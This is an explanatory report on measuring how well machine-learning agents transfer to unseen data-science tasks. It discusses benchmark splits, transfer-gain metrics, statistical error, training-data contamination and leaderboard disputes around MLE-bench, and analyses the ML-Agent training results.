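# How well machine-learning agents generalise to unseen tasks

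## Machine-learning agents, task splits and how transfer is measured

A machine-learning agent is a language model that solves a data-science task by writing code, running it, reading the results and revising. A user supplies a dataset and a goal, and the agent returns predictions from a model it trained. Researchers mostly test these agents on past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictor for a dataset. Scores have risen quickly. In *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024), the strongest agent earned at least a bronze medal in 16.9% of its attempts at 75 Kaggle competitions. In November 2026, the system in *Pro² Agent* (2026) won medals in 57 of the same 75 competitions (76.0%), with 48 hours per task.

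Developers increasingly train agents on some of these tasks, hoping to improve their performance on others, including those in fields such as ecology or medicine. Whether this works depends on which tasks the developers kept out of training, how much those tasks differ from the training tasks, and how well the language model would have done without the extra training.

### One attempt, from description to submission

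A task consists of a description, a dataset, a metric and a test set with hidden labels. In OpenVaccine, one of the MLE-bench competitions, entrants predict how mRNA vaccine molecules degrade. An agent would typically start by reading the description, which gives the target, the metric and the format of the answer file. It then lists the data folder, prints a few rows and writes a script that sets aside some labelled rows for validation, trains a simple model on the rest and prints the validation score. If the script crashes, the agent reads the error message and edits the code. Once the script works, the agent tries variations, such as another model, new features or longer training, and keeps those that raise the validation score. Finally, it applies the best version to the test rows and writes the predictions to a file, which a grading program compares with the hidden labels.

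At each step, the model's input is the task description plus every earlier action and its result. The full record of one attempt is called a trajectory.

The rules vary between benchmarks. Chan and colleagues allow 24 hours and one graphics processor per attempt, and their validation server checks the file's format without revealing a score. They also require that predictions come from a trained model, so the agent may not fill in answers from memory. *MLE-Dojo* (Qiang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) presents a training and test environment built from more than 200 Kaggle tasks. The agent chooses among five actions: request the task information, check code, execute code and score the submission, look up the history, or reset. It receives a score after every valid submission, which helps it much more than a format check alone.

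### The model and its scaffold

The language model only turns text into text. A surrounding program, called the scaffold or "harness", runs the code, returns the output and manages the text the model receives. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "agent" only for the model and scaffold together.

The scaffold can greatly affect an agent's score. Chan and colleagues tested GPT-4o in three scaffolds and got medal rates of 8.7%, 4.4% and 0.8%. The best scaffold, AIDE, is a program written for Kaggle competitions that searches over a tree of candidate solutions and keeps prompting the model until time runs out. The two general-purpose scaffolds, OpenHands and MLAB, often stopped early, sometimes within minutes, and MLAB tended to open files thousands of lines long that filled the model's context window. More elaborate search doesn't always help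 much. In *FML-bench* (2026), a benchmark of 18 machine-learning research tasks, a simple greedy search nearly matched the best tree search. Wiedmann and colleagues varied five parts of an agent's configuration on four scientific tasks and found that the information in the prompt mattered more than the time limit or the size of the model. Comparing a model before and after training is therefore of little use unless the scaffold, prompt and time limit stay fixed.

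A scaffold can also generalise when the agent inside it does not. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents*, distinguish generalisable frameworks from generalisable agents. A framework is generalisable if it gives good results on household tasks after training on household data, and on web tasks after training on web data. These results would not show how well the household-trained agent performs on web tasks.

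### How agents learn from tasks

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate demonstrations. Developers collect trajectories, often from a stronger model, and adjust the weights so that the model assigns higher probability to the action the demonstrator took at each step. Training minimises $-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$, averaged over trajectories, where $s_t$ is the history up to step $t$, $a_t$ is the demonstrator's action and $\pi_\theta$ is the model's probability for it. This takes relatively little compute because no experiments have to run during training. But the model practises only on situations the demonstrator reached, and the objective doesn't reward finding better actions than the demonstrator's.

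Reinforcement learning scores the model's own attempts and makes the behaviour in high-scoring ones more likely. It aims to maximise the expected reward $\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}[R(\tau)]$, where $\tau$ is a trajectory. This is slow for machine-learning agents because every attempt includes real training runs that take minutes to hours. *ML-Agent* (Liu, Chai and colleagues, 2025) avoids much of the wait by scoring single steps from stored trajectories. The developer also has to turn crashes, memory failures and metrics on different scales into one number. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier work as favouring reinforcement learning for transfer, because fine-tuning on demonstrations often over-specialises a model. But reinforcement learning can narrow the range of things the model tries, and most of that earlier work studied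 single-turn problems rather than agents.

### Generalising to new rows and to new tasks

"Generalisation" has two meanings here. In the usual machine-learning sense, a predictor learns from a task's training rows and has to work on its test rows. Agents can fail at this by trusting a misleading validation score. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) cite earlier experiments in which choosing the final submission by test score rather than validation score, which no real entrant could do, raised medal rates by 9 to 13 points. They traced most of the problem to noisy evaluation. When they scored every candidate on one fixed set of rows with labels hidden from the agent, the average leaderboard position rose by 13 percentile points at 24 hours.

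They call this a "generalization gap", but it doesn't measure whether an agent trained on one competition does better on another. That second kind of generalisation is about whether what an agent learned on seen tasks, which its developers used for training, helps it on unseen tasks, which they kept out. It is much harder to measure, if only because a dataset can have thousands of rows while a benchmark has a few dozen tasks.

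### What a split can hold out

The split is the rule that decides which tasks are seen. Papers use the word "unseen" for very different distances from the training tasks, roughly in this order:

- Another task from the same source. Qiang and colleagues divide their Kaggle tasks into 150 for training and 50 for testing. The data are new, but the style of description, the tidy files and the single metric stay the same.
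- Another data type, such as audio after training on tables and images. The agent needs other libraries and other model families.
- Another field. An ecology dataset may still be a table, but knowing which features make sense takes different background knowledge.
- Another kind of task, for instance reproducing a published analysis instead of predicting hidden labels. Habits that win competitions may not apply.
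- Another scaffold. The model meets tools with other names and feedback in another form, even if the task itself is familiar.
- Tasks published after the base model's training data ends. These may look quite ordinary. The point is that the model cannot have read about them.

The order is only approximate, and several shifts often occur together. Changing the interface can reduce transfer as much as changing the subject. Xi and colleagues trained agents in simulated shops, households and games, and link the weak transfer between them to differences in background knowledge, in what the agent observes and in which actions it can take. Zhang and colleagues object that papers claim generality without a common scale, with one claiming it for handling objects in various indoor settings and another for web tasks across travel, information services and shopping. They propose a standard hierarchy of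 fields and tasks within which researchers would have to place their claims. Until something like that exists, readers have to check what stayed the same between training and test.

### The seen–unseen gap and the transfer gain

Write $A$ for the trained agent's average score and $B$ for the base model's average score, where the base model is the language model before the agent training, in the same scaffold. Two numbers then describe a result:

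$$\text{seen–unseen gap} = A_{\text{seen}} - A_{\text{unseen}}$$

$$\text{transfer gain} = A_{\text{unseen}} - B_{\text{unseen}}$$

A small gap may not mean good generalisation. In an invented example, one team trains on two easy tasks and another on two hard ones, with each task scored from 0 to 100.

| Task | Base model | Agent 1, trained on P and Q | Agent 2, trained on R and S |
|---|---|---|---|
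| P (easy) | 60 | 70 | 60 |
| Q (easy) | 50 | 60 | 50 |
| R (hard) | 30 | 40 | 60 |
| S (hard) | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Seen–unseen gap | – | 65 − 35 = 30 | 55 − 55 = 0 |
| Transfer gain | – | 35 − 25 = 10 | 55 − 55 = 0 |

Agent 1 has a large gap, yet its training helped on the unseen tasks exactly as much as on the seen ones. Agent 2 has no gap at all and learned nothing that transfers. What misleads is the difference in difficulty, which a little algebra isolates:

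$$A_{\text{seen}} - A_{\text{unseen}} = (B_{\text{seen}} - B_{\text{unseen}}) + (A_{\text{seen}} - B_{\text{seen}}) - (A_{\text{unseen}} - B_{\text{unseen}})$$

The first bracket is the gap that existed before any training, the second is the gain on seen tasks and the third is the transfer gain. Separating them requires the base model's score on both sets. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also warns that an agent that acts at random probably has a gap of zero. The survey keeps the gap as a secondary measure for people who care most that an agent performs the same in use as in training.

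Xi and colleagues report that, after reinforcement learning in a simulated web shop, a small model scored 72.6 points higher than the base model in that shop and an average of 6.3 points higher in four other environments.

The transfer gain can be positive even if the agent gets no better at data science. In the experiments of Chan and colleagues, GPT-4o in its best scaffold produced a valid submission in only 54.9% of attempts. Training that merely taught a model like this to hand in a well-formed file would raise its score on unseen tasks, which is real and useful transfer.

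### What the scores hide

Accuracy on one task and squared error on another can't be meaningfully averaged, so papers convert raw scores to a common scale. The medal rate is the share of attempts that would have earned at least bronze on the original leaderboard. Bronze means the top 40% in a competition with fewer than 250 teams and the top 10% in one with a thousand or more. The medal rate changes only when an attempt crosses the bronze threshold, so a rise from the 5th to the 55th percentile on a hard task may leave it unchanged, as Hambardzumyan and colleagues point out. Their results show that the choice of metric can reverse a ranking. After 24 hours on 30 competitions, the rival system CobraAgent had a higher medal rate than their strongest system (78.9% against 72.2%), but a lower average percentile (72.7 against 81.5) and fewer than half as many golds.

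HumanRank, from Qiang and colleagues, is close to that percentile. A submission in position $p$ among $N$ entries scores $1 - p/N$, the share of human entrants it beats, averaged over Kaggle's public and private leaderboards. HumanRank registers small improvements anywhere on the leaderboard, which makes it a better training signal than medals. However, it doesn't show the size of the improvement in the original metric. On a crowded leaderboard, a change in the fourth decimal place may move a submission past hundreds of teams. The human baseline is also not fixed, since agents today have tools that entrants in older competitions lacked. *Learning to Ideate for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) instead scales the raw score between the worst and best human entries, so one very poor human submission can raise every agent's score.

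Liu and colleagues measure relative improvement, which does not require human entrants. They start the agent from a working script and compute $\beta\,(m - m_{\text{init}})/m_{\text{init}}$, where $m$ is the agent's average score over eight attempts, $m_{\text{init}}$ is the script's score, and $\beta$ is 1 or −1 so that positive always means better. The result depends heavily on the starting script. An increase from 10% to 20% accuracy counts as a 100% improvement, but an increase from 90% to 95%, which halves the errors, counts as under 6%. A few tasks with weak starting scripts can therefore dominate an average. For GPT-5 in the MLAB scaffold, Liu and colleagues report a mean improvement of 18.1% over 13 tasks, and three of those tasks account for 16.7 points of it.

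### How much a few tasks can show

On 22 tasks, the size of MLE-bench Lite (the low-complexity part of MLE-bench), one medal more or less moves the medal rate by 4.5 points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items in a benchmark as a random draw from a larger population that nobody observes. With one attempt per task, a medal rate $p$ on $n$ tasks then has a standard error of

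$$\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$$

At a medal rate of 50%, the standard error is about 11 percentage points on 22 tasks and about 16 on 10 tasks. An observed rate of 50% on 22 tasks is therefore compatible with a true rate of roughly 30% to 70%.

Repeating the attempts removes at most part of this error. It removes none if the agent always wins a medal on some tasks and never does on the rest. If the chance of a medal is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across tasks, Miller's formulas imply that endless repetition would reduce the 11 points to about 6, and only more tasks could reduce it further. Published error bars often leave out the error from the choice of tasks. Chan and colleagues report 16.9% with a standard error of 1.1 points from repeated runs, but the choice of those 75 competitions could account for up to about 4 points. That estimate assumes new tasks of the same sort, so it doesn't apply to a test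 in another field.

Repeating runs is still worthwhile. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found that single-run scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run, and Wiedmann and colleagues estimate that a reliable comparison of two configurations takes about five runs of each.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that the usual interval of two standard errors is typically too narrow on benchmarks with few tasks. The problem is worst for a perfect score. If an agent wins ten medals in ten tasks, the interval has zero width, as if the result were certain. The Wilson interval, one of the replacements the paper recommends, runs from about 72% to 100% for the same score.

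The transfer gain is also preferable because it is less noisy than the seen–unseen gap. It compares two models on the same tasks, so any difficulty a task poses for both models cancels out, whereas the gap compares different tasks. With 22 tasks in each set, medal rates near 50% and a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' results, the standard error is about 11 percentage points for the transfer gain and 15 for the gap.

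### New to the agent or new to the model

A task held out of an agent's training may still appear in the text on which its base model was trained. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* that generalisation should therefore have a stricter meaning. Classical machine learning draws training and test examples independently from the same distribution, so the two sets share patterns. That standard made sense when researchers trained each model from scratch on a known dataset. A language model, however, has trained on an unknown share of the public web, and many good test problems are hard to solve but easy to check, so they lose their value once the model has seen the answer. The paper argues that generalisation should mean success on tasks that are new to the model, and that test tasks should be deliberately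 unlike anything in its training. Its authors would treat a test as leaked once anyone has posted it online or sent it to a model, and would rely on a stream of new competitions even if that means giving up exact reproducibility.

The paper comes from Kaggle, which runs such competitions and so has an interest in the remedy. It also leaves open how similar a new task can be to earlier ones, a serious omission in data science, where almost any new table resembles thousands of old ones. But its diagnosis holds for every split of public Kaggle tasks. The transfer gain partly protects against remembered solutions, since the base model and the trained agent share the same early training and any such solutions should raise both scores. This protection fails if the agent's training made the model better at using what it remembers, because the resulting gain would look the same as new skill.

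## MLE-bench: are public Kaggle competitions new to the model?

*MLAgentBench* (Huang, Vora and colleagues, 2023) gave an early hint that agents do better on familiar data. It has 13 machine-learning tasks, some from Kaggle and some custom-built. According to Chan and colleagues, the agent starts from a simple working solution and succeeds if it improves the result by at least 10%. Success rates ranged from 100% on well-established datasets to 0% on recent Kaggle challenges, which may have opened after the models' training data ended.

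The models may have remembered the older datasets, but those datasets may also be easier. A dataset becomes established partly because it is clean and standard methods work on it, while a company that offers prize money usually has a harder problem. Thirteen tasks are too few to compare old and new tasks of similar difficulty.

MLE-bench appeared a year later, with many more tasks and no starting solution. It consists entirely of public Kaggle competitions, so the same doubt about whether tasks are new to the model applies to all of it.

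### Choosing the 75 competitions

Chan and colleagues began with the 5,673 completed competitions in Kaggle's public records of May 2024. They dropped the "Community Competitions", which Kaggle vets less carefully, and reviewed the remaining 586 by hand. They looked for problems relevant to current machine-learning work and excluded any whose grading they couldn't reproduce. They chose 75 for the benchmark and another seven for developing agents.

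MLE-bench estimates how long an experienced engineer would need to produce a sensible solution, excluding the time to train models. The 22 low-complexity competitions would take under two hours, the 38 medium-complexity ones two to ten hours, and the 15 high-complexity ones longer. The low-complexity group, called MLE-bench Lite, has eight image-classification tasks, four text-classification tasks, four tabular tasks and six others, including two on recordings of animal sounds. Lite takes far fewer resources to run, with 158 GB of data instead of 3.3 TB, but it is much easier. On the benchmark's public leaderboard, OpenAI's o1-preview model in the AIDE scaffold has a medal rate of 35.9% on Lite and 11.7% on the high-complexity tasks.

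Kaggle often keeps the test labels secret even after a competition ends. In those cases, Chan and colleagues split the public training data again, usually setting aside 10% of it as the new test set. To check that the new test set resembled the old one, they compared the scores of the competition's example submission on both. They then placed each agent's score on the final human leaderboard and applied Kaggle's medal thresholds, even in competitions that never awarded medals. The comparison with humans is approximate because the human entrants faced different test rows and often had weeks or months to work, though with older tools.

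The new splits also mean that the "hidden" labels come from files anyone could download from Kaggle, so a language model's training data may include the answers. This is plausible because Chan and colleagues found that the base version of GPT-4 could reproduce several rows of data from Kaggle's Titanic competition when given the first few. All 75 competitions had also ended by May 2024, so none is new to a model with later training data, and the whole benchmark has leaked by the standard of Sculley and colleagues.

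### Three checks for contamination

Chan and colleagues did look for signs that contamination had raised the scores. They began by measuring how familiar GPT-4o was with each competition. Language models tend to assign higher probability to text they have trained on, so the team defined familiarity with a document of $T$ tokens as the average probability that GPT-4o's base version gives each token after reading the ones before it:

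$$\text{familiarity} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

MLE-bench averaged GPT-4o's familiarity over each competition's main page and its five most popular discussion posts, where winners typically explain their approach. It then compared this average to GPT-4o's score, scaled between the example submission and the gold-medal threshold, and found no correlation.

This evidence against a large effect is not very strong. GPT-4o failed to submit a valid file in almost half of its attempts, which adds a lot of noise unrelated to what it remembered. With 75 competitions, a true correlation of 0.2 could easily go undetected. Familiarity also depends on how predictable the writing is, and popular competitions may have higher gold thresholds, which could hide a benefit from knowing them well.

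MLE-bench also reports an experiment in which all 75 competition descriptions were rewritten by hand to remove the competition's name and every mention of Kaggle. GPT-4o was run ten times on the new versions. If the model was matching a familiar problem to a memorised solution, its score should have dropped. Its medal rate was 8.4% (standard error 1.0), compared with 8.5% (standard error 0.6) on the originals.

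The difference has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so the results are compatible with a true drop of up to about 2.4 points, which is over a quarter of GPT-4o's score. The team also rewrote only the descriptions, not the datasets, so a model might still recognise a competition from its column names or unusual prediction target.

To check for copied code, the team used the plagiarism detector Dolos to compare each medal-winning program with the top 50 public notebooks from the same competition. A similarity above 60% would have disqualified the attempt, but they found no plagiarism. They also had GPT-4o search the agents' logs for broken rules, such as writing predictions by hand, then read the flagged cases and found no real violations.

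Together, these checks make it unlikely that GPT-4o won most of its medals by simple recall. They are much weaker evidence against a model remembering a winner's strategy and writing its own code for it, which Chan and colleagues concede is difficult to detect. The team also doesn't guarantee that the same holds for later models. That gap is serious because remembering a winning approach only helps a model that can carry it out. GPT-4o often failed at much simpler things, so memory may matter more for the stronger models that came after it.

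### An agent that matched a winner's design

A disputed leaderboard entry shows how hard this is to settle. The Korean company Dalpha submitted results for CobraAgent, which runs on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. BenMyoung presented the entry in *Add DALPHA MLE-Bench Results* on the benchmark's GitHub page and answered questions about it, including one about AI4Code, a competition to restore the order of shuffled notebook cells. The user pjwb-hue had found that none of 190 AI4Code results from other agents exceeded 0.836, while the bronze threshold was 0.853. CobraAgent scored between 0.855 and 0.861.

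After Dalpha published some of the agent's code, pjwb-hue compared it with the competition winner's November 2022 write-up and found six design choices in common. For example, both feed the whole notebook to the model as one sequence, predict each cell's relative position as a percentage, and keep notebooks with a shared ancestor on the same side of the validation split. The second-place solution was quite different. The published code uses a newer language model than the winner's, so a text comparison might not flag the similarities.

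Some of these choices are fairly natural, and any careful entrant might notice the shared ancestors. But all six together, in the only agent to win a medal, look more like recall than coincidence. pjwb-hue did not accuse the team of anything improper, and suggested that a model trained on public Kaggle pages could plausibly reproduce the approach by itself. BenMyoung had earlier credited the way CobraAgent gets out of dead ends, for example by bringing in a fresh agent. A log of the run could show whether the design appeared all at once or emerged from experiments, but Dalpha had no plans to release one.

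Teams now also post the code their agents wrote, which future models may train on and remember. LoongFlow's developers, for example, posted their agent's solutions for every competition in which it won a medal. A plagiarism check against Kaggle's top notebooks would not detect copying from these solutions.

OpenAI, which built MLE-bench, has stopped using another public benchmark over a similar concern. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains that scores on that test of software repair increasingly reflected how much of it a model had seen in training.

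### Competitions that opened after the training data ended

The obvious remedy is to use newer competitions. *TML-bench* (Pinchuk, 2026) tested ten open-weight models on four tabular Kaggle competitions, all of which opened after the models' pretraining data ended. The earliest competition opened in late October 2025, and the pretraining data ended between October 2023 and June 2025. Pinchuk switched off internet access during the runs and kept the test labels outside the agent's workspace. Each agent had 4, 10 or 20 minutes, and Pinchuk took the median of five successful runs per setting.

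MiniMax-M2.1 had the best overall score. On some tasks, the choice of model made little difference. In one competition, many of the median errors after 20 minutes were within a few ten-thousandths of each other. But in another, where agents had to predict which customers would leave a bank, the best model reached an AUC of 0.928 and Nemotron 3 Nano only 0.813. (AUC is the chance that the predictor ranks a random customer who left above a random one who stayed.) More time helped on average, but in 17 of the 40 combinations of model and competition, the median result got worse at some point as the time limit increased. The 20-minute runs also used different instructions, so time was not the only difference between them and the other runs.

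These results show that agents can build working predictors for competitions their models probably never read about. They don't show how much contamination inflates scores on older competitions, because Pinchuk included none. Even if he had, a large drop across all ten models might not appear in the scores, because the best model in each setting gets 1 and the worst gets 0, however well they perform.

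Five of the ten models, including MiniMax-M2.1, came out in December 2025, after the earliest competition had opened. The listed cutoffs cover only pretraining, so later training could have used newer material, though this seems unlikely for such small competitions. More fundamentally, a recent competition can pose a familiar problem. Predicting which bank customers will leave is a standard exercise, and two of the four competitions belong to Kaggle's long-running Playground Series, where lessons from past editions may carry over.

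A better test would compare two models with different training cutoffs on competitions from before, between and after the two cutoffs. If memory helps, the model with the later cutoff should have a larger advantage on the competitions in between, because only its training data could cover them. Differences in difficulty between competitions would largely cancel out, as they do in the transfer gain.

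### Overlap between MLE-Dojo and MLE-bench

An agent can also encounter Kaggle competitions during its own training. Qiang and colleagues' MLE-Dojo, an environment with more than 200 Kaggle tasks, supports supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers have since trained agents on its tasks and often evaluated them on MLE-bench.

MLE-bench and MLE-Dojo both take their competitions from Kaggle, and they overlap. Even random draws of 75 and 200 competitions from the 586 that Chan and colleagues screened would share about 26 on average. An agent trained on all of MLE-Dojo would therefore have practised on part of MLE-bench.

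Overlap between the training and test competitions is a worse problem than contamination of the base model, because practice on a test task helps only the trained agent and so directly inflates the transfer gain. Developers can prevent it by comparing the two lists and removing the shared competitions. They also need to look for reruns under other names, such as the "redux" in MLE-bench Lite of an earlier competition on telling dogs from cats.

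### The leaderboard dispute of 2026

An agent can also learn about the test set while working on a task. Teams add results to the MLE-bench leaderboard by proposing an edit to the benchmark's GitHub page. In February 2026, *Add LoongFlow MLE-Bench Results (Open Source)* (hundredwz, 2026) submitted a medal rate of 62.7% for LoongFlow. A user called AtrixTang read LoongFlow's code and objected that the system graded every candidate solution against the test labels, then used the scores to decide which candidates to develop further. Human entrants have to rely on their validation scores. AtrixTang argued that LoongFlow was instead searching over "a leaked answer key" and that such results belonged on a separate leaderboard.

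Another user, JunnHuo, pointed out that nobody could check whether teams with unpublished code were doing the same. A maintainer replied that the benchmark did not require teams to publish their code or full methods, and accepted the entry on February 20. The maintainers later moved LoongFlow and Disarray, which had led the board with 77.8%, to a separate table. Some people were dissatisfied because the move penalised teams that had been open about their methods.

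Test scores can be worth a lot. Chan and colleagues estimated how often an agent would win at least one medal in $k$ attempts at a competition. If $c$ of its $n$ recorded attempts won a medal, the estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

averaged over competitions. For o1-preview, this rose from 16.9% with one attempt to 34.1% with eight. An agent that can see its test score can pick out the medal-winning attempt in the same way. The comparison isn't exact, because these were eight separate attempts of up to 24 hours each, whereas LoongFlow compared candidates within one run. On the other hand, LoongFlow used the scores to guide the whole search and not just to choose at the end.

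Some labels leak without any such feedback. The benchmark's maintainers list four competitions whose public files give away, or nearly give away, the answers. In Random Acts of Pizza, the agent has to predict which requests for a free pizza succeeded, and one column can contain the name of the person who gave the pizza. These four competitions can account for up to 5.3 percentage points of the medal rate on the full benchmark, and the pizza task alone can account for 4.5 points on Lite. The maintainers have postponed the fixes to a second version so that existing results stay comparable.

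The entries also differ in time and hardware. Teams may depart from the standard 24 hours and single A10 graphics processor if they say so. Running times range from 12 to 36 hours. LoongFlow used two graphics processors, and CobraAgent had an A100 with 80 GB of memory. In the original experiments, hardware made no clear difference to GPT-4o, whose medal rate was 9.1% without a graphics processor, 8.7% with one and 10.2% with two. But in the logs the team inspected, GPT-4o never tried to use the second processor, and newer agents that train large models may well benefit from more hardware. Extra time does seem to help, as the system in *Pro² Agent* gained about five points when its limit doubled to 48 hours.

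Outside knowledge is harder to regulate. The rules forbid agents from viewing solutions online, yet several systems search the web for methods. The system in *Pro² Agent* first identifies what makes a task difficult, then looks for suitable model designs in papers and on web pages. For a famous dataset, the best published method may be the one that won the competition.

The maintainers paused new submissions on April 24, 2026. BenMyoung kept the CobraAgent entry open to await the new criteria. In May, warlockee (2026) posted a result anyway, in *Add Orze MLE-bench Lite results (90.91%, #1 on Lite)*, to have it on record. warlockee claims medals in 20 of 22 Lite competitions from a single run and states that the agent saw no test scores. However, the entry leaves out the New York taxi competition, where the team blames a faulty grader for the missing medal, and includes Spaceship Titanic,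 which isn't on the official Lite list. On the official list, Orze would have 19 medals, or 86.4%.

### Scores in late 2026

With the leaderboard paused, the most recent results come from papers. *From Experimental Artifacts to Solution Lineages* (Li, Murtadha and colleagues, 2026) reported in August that its system, Praxist, had won medals in 60 of the 75 competitions, 49 of them gold. Praxist runs several agents in parallel, records what each experiment showed, and passes the useful findings on to the next round. For comparison, Li and colleagues ran Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, with Opus 4.8, and it won 55 medals, 34 of them gold. Model use cost $38,370 for Claude Code and $3,054 for Praxist.

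| Date | System and model | Medal rate, all 75 | Medal rate, Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | AIDE, o1-preview | 17.1% | 35.9% |
| May 2025 | AIRA-dojo, o3 | 31.6% | 55.0% |
| December 2025 | ML-Master 2.0, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 56.4% | 75.8% |
| February 2026 | MLEvolve, Gemini 3 Pro (12 hours) | 61.3% | 80.3% |
| February 2026 | Disarray, four models (used test feedback) | 77.8% | 90.9% |
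| August 2026 | Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | 73.3% | – |
| August 2026 | Praxist | 80.0% | – |
| November 2026 | Pro² Agent (24 hours) | 70.7% | – |
| November 2026 | Pro² Agent (48 hours) | 76.0% | – |

*Pro² Agent* describes its 76.0% as the highest medal rate on the full benchmark, but Praxist had reported 80.0% three months earlier. The difference is three competitions, about what chance variation between runs could produce. How each system gets its feedback matters more. *Pro² Agent* describes a separate grading service that scores candidates on validation data. Praxist also scores its experiments with an external evaluator, and its result is comparable only if that evaluator never used the test labels during the search.

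The rise from 17% to between 70% and 80% in two years is too large for the known leaks to explain, and most of it probably comes from better models and scaffolds. The published contamination tests cover only GPT-4o, so it is unknown how much of the rise comes from models being trained on more text about these competitions.

The Claude Code result may be the most important one in the table for research on transfer. This general-purpose agent won medals in 73% of the competitions, so extra training on Kaggle tasks could raise its medal rate by at most 27 percentage points. Smaller models have much more room to improve, but a large transfer gain in a small model may come from learning skills that a stronger model already has.

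## ML-Agent: nine training tasks, ten unseen tasks

ML-Agent is one of the first attempts to train a small model for this work. Liu and colleagues built it from Qwen2.5-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, and trained it on nine tasks. It improved the starting script's score by an average of 18.0% on three of those tasks and 15.9% on ten unseen tasks. Two of the unseen tasks account for most of the 15.9%, so the small gap between the averages doesn't show almost complete transfer.

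### Ten thousand practice runs

ML-Agent works in the MLAgentBench environment and starts each task from a working script. It can list, copy and read files, get a summary of a file, request an edit, run a script, or finish. To request an edit, it describes the change in words, such as lowering the learning rate from 1e-4 to 1e-5, and a second model rewrites the code. When collecting training data, Liu and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct as the second model, which has more than four times as many parameters as ML-Agent. They kept the same environment settings for testing, so ML-Agent probably chose the experiments and read the results while the larger model wrote most of the code.

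The first of three training stages produced demonstrations. Agents tend to propose the same few changes in every run, which gives reinforcement learning few alternatives to compare. The team therefore had GPT-4o-mini write at least 100 ideas for improving a task's script, such as stopping training early or using higher-resolution images. They converted each idea into a vector representing its meaning and kept the ten farthest from the others. GPT-4o-mini then attempted the tasks with one to three of these ideas added to its instructions, for at most 15 steps and 30 minutes per attempt. This produced 10,000 trajectories, which the paper calls "expert" although GPT-4o-mini was a small, cheap model even then.

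In the second stage, supervised fine-tuning trained Qwen2.5-7B to imitate these trajectories. The fine-tuned model followed the required answer format and suggested a wider variety of edits than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the version Qwen's developers trained to follow instructions.

The third stage was reinforcement learning on single steps. The team drew 10,000 states from the stored trajectories, where a state is the history of an attempt up to some point. The model proposed one next action, the environment carried it out, and the result determined the reward. In symbols, training maximised

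$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{step}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^{\pi_e},\; a \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)}\,[R(s,a)]$$

where $d^{\pi_e}$ is the distribution of states that GPT-4o-mini reached and $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training. Ordinary reinforcement learning would draw the states from the model's own attempts. Stored states are much cheaper, but the model never practises getting out of trouble that it caused itself. It also gets no credit for an action that pays off several steps later.

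All three stages together cost about $323, and GPT-4o-mini's practice runs made up two thirds of that.

### A reward that favours safe edits

For the reward, Liu and colleagues distinguish three cases:

$$R(s_t,a_t) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{invalid action or error} \\ 0.5 & \text{valid action that edits nothing, or a resource failure} \\ \sigma\big(\alpha\,(m_{t+1}-m_t)\big) & \text{edit that runs successfully} \end{cases}$$

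Here $m_t$ and $m_{t+1}$ are the task's scores before and after the edit, and $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ maps any number to between 0 and 1. The factor $\alpha = 100/(m_{\text{best}} - m_{\text{init}})$ converts the change in score to a percentage of the gap between the starting script's score and the best human score. When lower scores are better, $\alpha$ is negative, so an improvement always counts as positive.

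An edit that covers 1% of that distance earns 0.73, and one that covers 5% earns 0.993, so larger improvements add almost nothing to the reward. Listing the files earns 0.5, and an edit that makes the score worse earns less. An edit that crashes half of the time can't beat listing the files on average, however much it improves the score when it runs. The reward therefore pushes the model towards small changes that run reliably, a habit that should be useful on almost any task.

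### What the ten tasks hold out

According to the paper's text, four of the nine training tasks come from MLAgentBench and five from MLE-bench, but its task list shows five from MLAgentBench and four from MLE-bench. Of the nine, four use images, three use tabular data, one uses text and one uses a graph of academic papers. Liu and colleagues chose them partly because they run quickly. All ten unseen tasks come from MLE-bench. The team meant them to be harder, but six are in MLE-bench Lite and the other four are in the medium-complexity group.

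Every data type in the ten unseen tasks also appeared in training. By the paper's labels, four tasks use images, four use text and two use tabular data. The only new kind of task is cleaning up scanned documents, where the output is an image instead of a label or a number. Audio, time series and multi-modal data appear only in five additional tasks, covered below.

Much else stayed the same, including the available actions and the prompt format. GPT-4o-mini also wrote the starting scripts for all the MLE-bench tasks. The test therefore uses new datasets and some new subjects, but the agent works on them in a familiar way.

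The team scored the agent on only three of the nine training tasks: classifying the small photographs in CIFAR-10, predicting house prices and rating the English in student essays. According to the task list, all three come from MLAgentBench. The 2.1-point gap between seen and unseen tasks compares three tasks from one benchmark with ten from another, so it is very weak evidence about generalisation.

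### Two tasks carry the average

The closest available baseline for measuring the transfer gain is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in MLAB, the scaffold that comes with MLAgentBench. ML-Agent's training started from plain Qwen2.5-7B, but the Instruct version is probably the fairer comparison because the plain version is poor at following instructions. The table gives each agent's average percentage improvement over the starting script.

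| Unseen task | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | ML-Agent | Transfer gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying individual whales | 12.25 | 72.89 | 60.64 |
| Cleaning scanned documents | 2.10 | 52.38 | 50.28 |
| Classifying leaves | 2.52 | 13.87 | 11.35 |
| Matching phrases in patents | 3.75 | 12.96 | 9.21 |
| Telling icebergs from ships | −6.32 | 1.41 | 7.73 |
| Identifying horror authors | −0.46 | 1.76 | 2.22 |
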